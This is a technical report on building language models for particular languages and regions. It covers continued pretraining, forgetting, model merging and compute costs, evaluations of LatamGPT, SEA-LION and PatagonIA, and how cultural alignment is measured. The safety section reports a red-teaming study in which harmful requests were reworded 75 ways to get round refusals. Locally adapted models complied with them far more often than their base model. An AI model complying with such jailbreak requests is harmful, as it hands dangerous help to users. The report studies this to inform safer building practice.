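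Tuning only on English can also leave a model answering in the wrong language. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), a model tuned on English problems answered in the wrong language about 76 per cent of the time when the prompt did not control the language. With that control, the problem almost vanished, and the model solved 54.2 per cent of a multilingual mathematics test. Replacing some of the English examples with the same problems in Russian raised this to 57.9 per cent. Translating some existing examples may therefore help more than writing new English ones.

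### Starting from an existing model

AI Singapore, a national research programme, built version 3 of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from foreign base models. According to its 2025 technical report, it took Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and trained each on about 200 billion more tokens.

The builder needs a base model with a licence that allows modified versions, a size that users can run, and some existing ability in the language. Scores on English tests are a poor guide to that ability. The tokenizer is worth checking separately, because it determines how many tokens the finished model needs for a given text. A model that uses Qwen3's tokenizer, for example, needs as many tokens for Hindi as Qwen3 does.

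#### Extending the vocabulary

A builder who likes the base but not its tokenizer can add tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits the Basque word *etxean* into *et*, *xe* and *an*, and the builder adds the whole word as one token. The model stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token, and the new one has none. Random numbers would be a bad start. The later layers of the model could make nothing of them, the penalties would be large, and the training program would disturb good weights in trying to reduce them. A common remedy is to begin with the average of the old pieces:

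v(etxean) = [v(et) + v(xe) + v(an)] ÷ 3

The builder similarly estimates each new token's output vector, which the model uses to calculate that token's probability. Many builders then train only the new vectors for a while before training the rest of the model.

The average is only a rough guess, because *et* and *an* also occur in words that have nothing to do with houses. The new token must appear many times in training before its vector is any good, and tokens for rare words may never appear often enough. A builder with little training text may do better to accept the extra pieces. AI Singapore kept the original tokenizers for SEA-LION version 3.

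#### Continued pretraining, forgetting and replay

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on new text, using the same method as the original training. If all the new text is Basque, the training adjusts the model's weights only to predict Basque better. The model's English, mathematics and programming depend on the same weights, so these abilities can get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

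The usual protection is replay, which means mixing text like the old training text into the new. If a share r of the text is replay, the program in effect minimises

loss = (1 − r) × loss on new text + r × loss on old text

When builders train a foreign base model on a new language, they can mix in text similar to its original training data so that it keeps what it has already learned. With too little of this text the model forgets, and with too much it learns the new language slowly. For SEA-LION, AI Singapore used a little over half Southeast Asian text, and English and code for the rest. Builders seldom know what data the base model was trained on, so they have to guess which text to use in its place.

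Foroutan and colleagues saw both effects. They trained some models on English alone, then switched to the full mix of languages. The loss on English rose at first but later fell again, since English was still part of the mix.

The learning rate also makes it harder to continue training an existing model. Developers lower the rate towards the end of pretraining so that the model settles. Anyone who continues training has to raise it again to teach the model much, and this can undo some of what the model knows. The Apertus team kept the rate constant for most of the run, partly so that they could resume training without raising it again. OpenEuroLLM has published Prelude's weights from before and after the final reduction, and the earlier weights give other developers a better starting point.

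#### Restoring the assistant

Continued pretraining on plain text also weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. The builder can tune it again with examples in the local language, if there are enough. Latxa's developers reported in 2025 that starting with a model already tuned to follow instructions works better. Their Basque model, built on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, did well without training on any Basque instructions.

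Merging offers a cheaper repair. Developers often publish a model both before and after instruction tuning, and the difference between the two sets of weights is roughly what the tuning taught. A builder who started with the untuned version can add that difference to the new weights:

merged weights = local weights + λ × (tuned weights − untuned weights)

This takes minutes and requires no training, but λ has to be found by trial and error. If it is too low, the model doesn't follow instructions, and if it is too high, the model may revert to English. The two models must also have the same shape, so a builder who has extended the vocabulary has to treat the token vectors separately.

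In 2025 the makers of Typhoon, a Thai family of models, merged their 70-billion-weight model with a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. This added a skill they had not trained themselves, and the computing cost about $120. The merge was possible because both models were based on the same Llama design.

### How much computing each route takes

A simple formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

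C = 6ND

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations again, so the total is six. (In "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only those.)

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
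| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 70B, from scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| ALIA, from scratch, main stage | 40.4 billion | 9.37 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 8B, from scratch | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Prelude, from scratch | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| A 70B base model, continued | 70 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| SEA-LION version 3 on Llama, continued | 8 billion | 200 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |

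Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a more detailed method and calculated 6.74 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for Apertus 70B, so the formula is off by 7 per cent. Continuing to train a model of the same size on 300 billion tokens takes a fiftieth as much computing because it uses a fiftieth as many tokens. That is also less than a quarter of the computing used to train Prelude, although the resulting model is nearly eight times as large.

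The main run of Apertus 70B used about 6 million processor-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 processors. At the same speed per processor, the continued run would need about 120,000 processor-hours, or about eleven weeks on 64 processors, which a university could manage. Both figures exclude failed attempts, trial runs and the work on the data.

Starting from a foreign base saves computing because another developer has already trained that base. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so its 70-billion-weight version took roughly as much computing as Apertus. Many languages also have less than 300 billion tokens of text. At four tokens a word, FineWeb2's Swahili text would come to about 2.3 billion tokens, so a Swahili project would run out of text long before those eleven weeks were up.

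### Between the two routes

Some models have weights of their own but owe other things to a foreign model. What they take over varies a great deal.

| What the builder borrows | Example | What comes with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Prelude, from Alibaba's Qwen3 | A proven design, but no knowledge or opinions |
| Tokenizer | Apertus, from Mistral | The way words split, and so the token cost of each language |
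| Vision encoder | Naver Cloud in South Korea, from Qwen | Trained weights for handling images |
| Synthetic text | ALIA, from DeepSeek-V3 | Some of the other model's facts, phrasing and mistakes |
| Ratings of answers | Apertus, from models based on Llama and Qwen | Some of the other model's idea of a good answer |

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are and what calculation each performs. Prelude has 36 layers and closely follows Qwen3's public architecture, which Alibaba cannot withdraw, but OpenEuroLLM trained the weights itself.

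A vision encoder is a separate network that turns a picture into vectors, which the language model then processes much as it processes tokens. A builder who borrows an encoder takes over its trained weights. The encoder may read signs well in Chinese or English but poorly in the local script, and training only the language model further won't recover what the encoder misses. South Korea's government excluded Naver Cloud from its contest for a national model over this kind of borrowing.

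Synthetic text brings another model's influence in through the training data. OpenEuroLLM and its partners used it because most European languages have too little collected text. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, describes a six-month project called MultiSynt that generated trillions of tokens in several languages, and Prelude's training data include some of this material. Synthetic text can cover subjects missing from a small language's own web pages, but it can also add the other model's errors and translated-sounding phrases. As its share of the training data grows, a smaller share of genuine text is left to correct them.

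Apertus has this kind of foreign influence at the very end of its training, when the model learns to prefer better answers. The team had five Llama and Qwen models, as well as Apertus itself, answer about 450,000 prompts. A rating model built on Llama scored the answers on ordinary topics. For controversial topics, the team wrote a charter of Swiss principles and had Qwen3-32B rate each answer against it from 1 to 9. Where the charter leaves room for interpretation, the ratings depend on how Qwen, a Chinese model, applies it.

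## What local training gains and loses: language, knowledge and safety

LatamGPT, a model for Latin America, scores slightly higher on regional knowledge than the assistant Meta built from the same base, but much lower on mathematics and academic questions. AI Singapore has kept its models for Southeast Asia competitive by moving to newer base models, and they have ranked near the top of a regional leaderboard. Local training can also make models less safe. In one comparison, models adapted for Thai and the Nordic languages complied with harmful requests two to three times as often as the Llama model they came from.

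### What LatamGPT learned

Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates LatamGPT. The team continued pretraining the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 230 billion words of text from the region, then tuned it to follow instructions. CENIA released the weights on 1 June 2026 without benchmark scores.

That month, vgaraujov, an outside researcher who knows some of the team, published *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, which compares the model in Spanish with three other instruction-tuned models. One is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta made from the same base. The other two, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, are less than half the size and came out about two years after Llama 3.1.

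| Test | Questions | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
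| EQ-Bench (understanding emotions) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

The scores are percentages, except for EQ-Bench, which has its own scale from 0 to 100. Gemma's HeadQA score is below what random guessing would give and is almost certainly a measurement error.

CENIA released both culture tests, CHOCLO and Trueque, which cover subjects such as food, wildlife, traditions and public figures. The models wrote free-form answers, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each one matched the reference answer. CHOCLO's questions are machine-generated, while people reviewed those in Trueque.

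On CHOCLO, LatamGPT beat Llama Instruct by 1.9 points and was ahead at every level of difficulty. CHOCLO has so many questions that chance can't explain the difference, but the difference is small. Llama Instruct missed about 65,000 questions, and LatamGPT missed about 2,000 fewer. On Trueque, LatamGPT was 13 questions ahead out of 500, which could easily be chance.

LatamGPT's lead over Gemma on CHOCLO is much larger, at 8.2 points. Most of that lead does not come from CENIA's regional text, because Llama Instruct beats Gemma by 6.3 points without such training. Size is a likelier reason, since a model with more weights can store more rare facts. vgaraujov instead credits the regional text with supplying facts that the newer models had never seen.

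CHOCLO could also favour LatamGPT if its questions came from texts in the model's training corpus. Outsiders couldn't check this in June because CENIA had not yet published the corpus.

All of these gains are in Spanish, which already has plenty of text. The corpus includes some Indigenous languages, but the documentation lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported (a copy is on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in a user's re-upload of the whole model, StudioRose95's *aaaaaaaaaaaaa*). The evaluation has no questions in Quechua or Guarani, so whether LatamGPT is useful to their speakers is still unknown.

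### What it lost, and why

LatamGPT scored 15.7 points lower than Llama Instruct on MMLU-ProX and solved 25 fewer of the 250 mathematics problems. The most obvious explanation is catastrophic forgetting during the continued pretraining.

The first version of the evaluation, vgaraujov's *Local Knowledge at a Price*, treated forgetting as the established cause and described the Llama scores as those of LatamGPT's own base model. The revised version attributes those scores to Llama Instruct and presents forgetting as a hypothesis. The correction matters because LatamGPT differs from Llama Instruct both in its added regional pretraining and in its instruction tuning, which CENIA did instead of Meta. Either difference could have lowered LatamGPT's scores. Separating their effects would require testing the weights from after the regional pretraining but before the instruction tuning, which CENIA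 had not released.

Indirect evidence suggests that the pretraining lowered LatamGPT's score. Meta's instruction tuning raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 79.3 to 83.6 on MMLU, an older and easier benchmark related to MMLU-ProX. If tuning normally adds a few points to a model's score, it is unlikely to have lowered LatamGPT's by sixteen.

It is not a strong argument, though, because it only shows what Meta's tuning did. A smaller or less careful round of tuning could make a model worse at formatting its answers. On MMLU-ProX, MGSM and EQ-Bench, the model has to write an answer that a program can find and check. HeadQA, the one general test where LatamGPT kept level, is normally scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, so formatting doesn't affect the score. LatamGPT's Hugging Face page also lists a report of the model repeating the word "assistant" in a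 loop. Faults like this could account for part of the drop, but LatamGPT still solves 79 per cent of the mathematics problems, so it can't be getting the format wrong very often.

CENIA promised a technical report with details of the data and training stages, which should show whether the team used replay to limit forgetting.

Every score comes from a single run, except Gemma's on HeadQA. Gemma and Qwen ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so they could probably do better on the academic questions. The CHOCLO and Trueque scores are useful for comparing these four models, but they are not official because the evaluation used only part of CENIA's scoring method. The author calls the evaluation a preview.

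Official scores do not seem to have been published since. In late July, LatamGPT's Hugging Face page still offered only the June model. In October, CENIA signed a two-year agreement under which Microsoft is contributing cloud computing to maintain and extend LatamGPT, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

For now, someone choosing a model for Spanish has little reason to pick LatamGPT for general work. Its weights alone take about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory. Gemma 4 31B needs less than half as much at the same precision and does better on every test in the table except CHOCLO and HeadQA, and the HeadQA measurement is faulty.

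### Other regional models

Another Latin American model, PatagonIA, specialises in Chilean Spanish. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, tested it on LatamQA, a set of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions they generated from Wikipedia articles about 20 countries. They left LatamGPT's row blank, to be filled in after its official release.

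| Model | Latin American questions in Spanish | Questions about Spain in Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-large | 85.4% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| PatagonIA | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% | 76.0% |

PatagonIA scored well on this measure, but two general models from France scored higher on questions about Latin America. Karmim and colleagues write that PatagonIA does not outperform GPT-4.1-mini either, though their own figures put it half a point ahead. Every model, even PatagonIA, did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. The paper gives no score for a base model, so it is impossible to tell how much PatagonIA gained from local training.

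The Southeast Asian results are more favourable to local training. AI Singapore's SEA-HELM leaderboard tests models in languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Filipino. Its tasks include translation, summarising, reasoning, grammar, cultural knowledge and recognising abusive text. AI Singapore also enters its own SEA-LION models on the leaderboard.

| SEA-LION version | Base model | Reported result on SEA-HELM |
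| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 4 (Gemma) | Gemma 3 27B | Fourth of 55 models; first for Tamil and Filipino |
| Version 4 (Qwen), November 2025 | Qwen3-32B | First among open models under 200 billion weights |
| Version 4.5 (Qwen), May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | No scores in its documentation |

The first result comes from Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The second is in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) and TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), which states the size limit explicitly. Google and Alibaba supplied the base models they were writing about. An April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, in a private repository called *gemma4 SEA*, still ranked the Qwen version first, now out of 62 models.

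Ranking first among open models of limited size is worthwhile, but the comparison excludes closed frontier models. The ranking also doesn't show what AI Singapore's training added, because Qwen3-32B might have ranked high without it.

The Gemma-based SEA-LION version 4 averages 55.8 over 11 tasks, against 42.8 for plain Gemma 3 27B, according to Wizwand's *Low-Resource Multilingual Understanding on ASEAN Lang*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results. That 13-point gain is far larger than LatamGPT's on CHOCLO. The page also lists another method, OptiMer, which reached 68.4 when applied to plain Gemma and 68.1 when applied to SEA-LION, so a builder using OptiMer would have gained nothing by starting from SEA-LION. The page is a second-hand source, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

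FilBench, a leaderboard for Filipino, shows that a local model can do well for its size and still be far from the best. In November 2025 it listed SEA-LION version 3, with 9 billion weights, directly below Qwen3-32B, which scored 57.7. GPT-4o, a closed general model that was by then about 18 months old, scored 74.3. The 9-billion-weight model may be the best option for a school that can only afford a small machine, but it isn't for someone who can use a closed model online.

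### Safety after local training

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests mostly in the last stages of training, from a small number of examples compared with the rest of its training data. Local training can weaken these refusals in the same way that it weakens mathematical ability, because training on a collection of news articles does not penalise the model for becoming more willing to help with a crime. Instruction tuning can make this worse if the assistant does what the user asks in every example, because the model learns to do the same.

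Some projects start from a model that has had no safety tuning. LatamGPT was built on the version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had not yet tuned as an assistant, so CENIA's team had to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests or leave that to others. The slide deck *LatamGPT* (Florez, 2026), by the engineer who announced the release, lists a third stage, training on preferred and rejected answers. BSC used this kind of training partly to make ALIA safer. The released LatamGPT model is named after the second stage, so the team probably published it without the third.

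Chae and colleagues compared the safety of small models from several countries. They presented ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm, each in 75 ways meant to get round a refusal. Llama3-8B complied 15.6 per cent of the time. Two models built on Llama3-8B, Typhoon from Thailand and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, complied about two to three times as often. Among models from smaller companies that mainly serve their domestic market, compliance rates ranged from 32.2 to 73.6 per cent.

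Ordinary users do not talk to a model like this, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often they would get a harmful answer. They also come from only ten requests and one method of attack. The difference between Llama and its descendants is more informative, because the test was the same for all three models, but it doesn't show whether local training removed the refusals or whether the builders started with untuned weights and added too few refusals. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either descendant, which fits both explanations.

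The models in this test are also old. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and a builder in 2026 has better base models and safety data. But these don't help if the builder leaves safety to someone else. In *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the documentation for its May 2026 model, AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that it did not test the model against adversarial prompts. Alibaba had already tuned the base model as an assistant, so some of the base model's refusals may have survived, but the documentation gives no figures on this. LatamGPT's documentation likewise makes anyone who builds a service with the model responsible for supplying the filters and monitoring.

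That division of work may be reasonable for a bank with its own security staff, but it is less reasonable for a small charity that downloads a "national" model and assumes the state has checked it.

Builders have several ways to keep or restore refusals:

- They can mix safety examples into the local tuning data, which is replay applied to refusals. These should include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, or the model may start refusing those too.
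- They can write safety examples in the local language. Translations of American examples will miss local slurs, local scams and local ethnic conflicts, and a model that refuses in English may not recognise the same request in Thai.
- They can tune the model for safety again after all other training, so that later stages don't undo the work.
- If they started from untuned weights, they can merge in the base developer's tuning. This may bring some refusals with it, but the builder has to check.
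- They can put a separate filter in front of the model. AI Singapore publishes a family of models called SEA-Guard for this purpose. A filter protects only the services that use it, and anyone who downloads the weights can run them without one.

To find out whether any of this has worked, a builder needs to run the same safety test on the base model and the finished one, in English and in the local language. Neither LatamGPT's documentation nor SEA-LION's reports such a test. Testing costs little compared with training the model, and governments that fund these projects could require it.

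### Whether the gains outlast the next general model

Even a real gain over the base model may not matter for long. In the first version of the LatamGPT evaluation, vgaraujov argued that a project that adapts a base model inherits its limits, and that no amount of regional text will make a 2024 Llama model reason like a 2026 model.

The results mostly bear this out. Gemma 4 31B beats LatamGPT by 37 points on MMLU-ProX, and by 13 on Trueque, which is a test of Latin American culture. Something similar seems to have happened in Arabic. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from a Stanford research centre, open models built for Arabic did worse than the other groups of models, while four of the top ten places went to general open-weight models. Stanford points out that age may explain this, since the newest Arabic family it tested dated from October 2024. (A bug affected the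 first version of the leaderboard, as Stanford reported in June 2026, so small differences in rank may mean little.)

CHOCLO is the exception, since LatamGPT still leads two newer models there. But those models are much smaller, and the evaluation includes no frontier model. The best closed model scored well above the best open-weight one on the native exams in INCLUDE-2.0, so LatamGPT's lead on CHOCLO might well disappear against a stronger model.

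One answer to the objection is to adapt again. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4*, a collection of downloadable models, includes versions built on Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. Six months after the first large Qwen version, AI Singapore had moved to the newer Qwen3.6. This time it used distillation instead of continued pretraining, and then merged models. In distillation, a smaller model learns to match a larger one's next-token probabilities. The larger model was Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights, and the training text was AI Singapore's own collection of instructions in Southeast Asian languages.

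With this approach, the weights are disposable and the local data are the lasting asset. vgaraujov makes the same point about LatamGPT, whose corpus and tests could help improve any later model. The approach only works if local training can still improve the next general model, and there is little evidence on whether it can. AI Singapore's documentation does not report how much version 4.5 improves on plain Qwen3.6-27B, the figure a funder would most want.

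Local facts can also come from outside the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tested this in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, using a general Qwen model of only 3 billion weights and 5,848 questions from LatamQA. The model answered 60.2 per cent correctly on its own and 93.4 per cent with the five most relevant passages from Spanish Wikipedia. In a smaller test on Portuguese questions about literature, its score rose from 53.4 to 93.2 per cent.

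The test was close to ideal for retrieval because the program searched the same articles the questions came from, and only those on the right subject. A real question may have no matching article, and Poulenard and colleagues note that Wikipedia covers oral traditions and crafts poorly. Even so, a builder who mainly wants a model to get facts about Peru right should try retrieval before paying for training on 300 billion tokens. Retrieval helps less with a language the model can barely write, since a model that can't form a sentence in Guarani won't learn how from five passages. The case for changing the weights is stronger for such languages.

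Some users also can't send their text to an outside company, however good its model is. The Canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model translated them better than Llama Scout, a general open-weight model from Meta. Apertus was some way behind the best general models by then, but this hardly matters for documents that must stay inside the administration. The Gemma version of SEA-LION version 4 runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a clinic or a law office could also use it without sending confidential text elsewhere.

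Gemma and Qwen run just as privately as a locally trained model, so the locally trained model has to do the user's task better than the general models that fit on the same machine. Ticino's model beat Llama Scout at translation, but this doesn't show how much the fine-tuning added to plain Apertus or how a newer open model would have done. LatamGPT is harder to justify, because a machine large enough to run it could run Gemma 4 31B with memory to spare.

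## What cultural fit means and how it is measured

LatamGPT's small lead over Llama was on questions of fact. Builders who promise a model that fits the local culture usually mean more than factual knowledge. Depending on the builder, cultural fit can refer to knowledge, values, manners or the treatment of disputed history. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) notes that common benchmarks reduce cultural judgement to a single score or label. A good score for one kind of fit is weak evidence about the others.

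### Four kinds of fit

| Kind of fit | Example question | A good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural knowledge | What does an Igbo family in Nigeria read into a kola nut that breaks into five parts? | The meaning that Igbo people give it |
| Value alignment with a culture | From 1 to 10, how important is God in your life? | A number close to what people in the country say |
| Manners and style of address | A taxi driver in Tehran waves away the fare. What should the passenger do? | Offer again, because the refusal is probably a courtesy |
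| Treatment of disputed history | Who invented radio? | Disputed: many Italians would name Marconi, and many Russians Popov |

A model can contain information about a culture without applying that culture's values or customs. It may correctly report how Nigerians rate the importance of God in published surveys and still choose a 5 when asked for its own answer. *Taarof*, the Iranian custom in the taxi example, is well documented, but *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models were worse than people at recognising when it applies. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for advice. Models could tell opposing cultural values apart but didn't apply them consistently, even when told to speak as someone from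 a particular country.

A model may have learned every competing claim about a disputed historical event, but its answer still has to put one first. If it says that Marconi invented radio when asked in Italian and that Popov did when asked in Russian, it suits both audiences, but its answers contradict each other.

It isn't obvious that a model should reflect its users' values. A bank's assistant needs local knowledge and good manners, but customers gain nothing if its answers also reflect the average national opinion on abortion.

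### From survey answers to a distance

Most tests of values borrow their questions from surveys of people, the best known of which is the World Values Survey. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the survey's 2017–2021 wave covered 153,716 people in 80 countries, mainly through face-to-face interviews.

To put the same question to a model, a researcher pastes it into a prompt with the numbered options and an instruction to reply with a number only. Models often decline personal questions, so Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, replaced "your life" with "human life". Answers can vary from one run to the next, so researchers often repeat each question and take the average or the most common answer. They then convert every scale to run from 0 to 1:

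scaled answer = (answer − lowest option) ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

A 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.5. The table shows scaled averages for a model and two countries. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Model | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of religion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Trust in other people | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Respect for authority | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

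A common measure of distance is the mean of the squared differences:

distance to A = (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 = 0.057

distance to B = (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ÷ 3 = 0.020

For comparison, Libovický gives human figures of 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The invented model is about as close to country B as Western countries are to one another.

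On this measure, a model that chose the middle of every scale would be 0.047 from country A, closer than the model in the example, even with no information about the country. This may affect real results. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, scored ten models from 0 to 1 for similarity to Europeans. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.745 and 0.708, and both tended to choose the middle option. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also found that models' scores for every country bunched near the middle, and concluded that raw distance is not enough.

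Another survey, VSM13, has 24 questions and gives each country a score on six dimensions defined by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. One of them is power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power:

power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the average answer to question 7, and C is a constant that puts the midpoint at 50. The multipliers are large, so a one-point change in the average answer to one question moves a dimension by 25 to 40 points. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) ran each model 50 times to imitate a population, then added up its absolute differences from a country on all six dimensions. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was a total of 52 points from the United States.

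### What changes a model's answers

The order of the answer options has a large effect on how models answer survey questions. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on several versions of 62 World Values Survey questions, in 167,400 simulated interviews. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5 per cent to about twentyfold. When the options were reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer on 69 per cent of the questions, while the smallest Llama model changed its answer on all of them.

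Changing the format of a survey question can shift a model's answers by more than the differences between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the options on 180 survey questions, or had five models reply in words instead of numbers. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

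Wording matters too. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart that places countries by their values on two axes. They varied the instructions in 30 ways and calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) ÷ spread between models

The noise was larger than the typical difference between models for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question (42 per cent). Changing the tone of the instructions moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its initial one in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt.

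Many models often avoid choosing an answer when they don't have to. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models 62 political statements with four options but didn't insist on a choice. Even the model that chose most often failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. Forcing a choice can also create a preference. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in different countries, it favoured some nationalities if it had to choose between them, but it always chose "no preference" when that was an option.

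How the program picks tokens also affects the result. In one of Libovický's tests, a Mistral model was 0.022 from the American average when the program drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 0.188 when it always took the most likely one. The first is a typical distance between two Western countries, and the second is well over twice the distance between Germany and Iran.

Most of these models are old, but newer ones do not always give consistent answers. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, and DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time on only 15 per cent of the questions, compared with 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

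With methods this sensitive, studies can reach opposite conclusions. Luther and Brown found the DeepSeek models further from China than from any other country they tested. Negru and colleagues found that Chinese models lean towards Chinese values and American models towards American ones. They used 281 statements from a debating website, scored on Hofstede's dimensions, and prompted the Chinese models in Chinese. But their main comparison kept only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates any difference between the groups.

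The broad finding that models favour self-expression, as most Western countries do, has held up better. Every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. But they asked every question in English. They couldn't place AceGPT, which was made for Arabic, because it refused to answer the question on national pride. A survey in English also can't show whether AceGPT would answer more like people in Arab countries if asked in Arabic.

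### Differences within a country

A country's average answer can be 5.5 because everyone chose 5 or 6, or because half the people chose 1 and half chose 10. In the second case, a model that answers 5.5 is far from everyone's answer.

Wightman and colleagues compared their ten models with 50,116 individual people in 30 countries. For each question, they calculated

similarity = 1 − (difference between the two answers ÷ number of options)

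and averaged the results for each person. The models were closer to people with more education and money, and further from religious people. Muslims scored about 0.05 below Protestants. The gap between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest, was larger still, at 0.09.

A person's country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in similarity, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics, such as education, income and religion, raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent. Country matters, but a model tuned to the national average would still suit some citizens much better than others.

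*Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark* (2025) proposes a score that reflects some of the disagreement among respondents. A model that picks an option chosen by 60 per cent of respondents gets 0.6 for that question, and one that picks a minority view gets less, but not zero. The benchmark scores knowledge questions by accuracy, because they have a right answer.

Even this score treats each question separately, although people's opinions on different questions are linked. Someone who wants a larger role for religion, for example, is more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. The Mistral model that came so close to the American averages did not reproduce these links. By Libovický's measure, its pattern differed from the American one by 1.62, while no two of the human populations he compared differed by more than 0.95.

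### Tests of cultural knowledge

A multiple-choice test is simpler to score, since a program can just count the correct options. CulturalBench, for example, has 1,696 questions on 45 regions. People answer 92.4 per cent correctly, and the best model in the original study answered 61.5 per cent correctly. But some questions, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, have several right answers.

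Other tests reuse the same questions for every country. BLEnD, which covers 16 countries, uses questions collected from native speakers, with the name of the country replaced each time. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) points out that this produced a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where nobody celebrates Thanksgiving.

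Questions about well-known facts do little to distinguish between models. A country's kings, novelists and monuments are widely covered on the web, so they are in every developer's training data. Branco and colleagues cite a test in Chinese and Spanish on which most models scored between 70 and 90 per cent from the start. A locally trained model has little room to do better on such a test, even if it answers questions about everyday life much better.

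Multiple-choice questions also overstate what models know, because the options hint at the answer. Uzor and colleagues wrote 296 questions on Igbo culture and asked each one both with four options and as an open question. In English, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99 per cent of the time. But when models had to explain the same customs in two to four sentences, native speakers found most of them badly lacking in accuracy and cultural detail. The models had the same gaps in knowledge in both languages, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language and tone worse.

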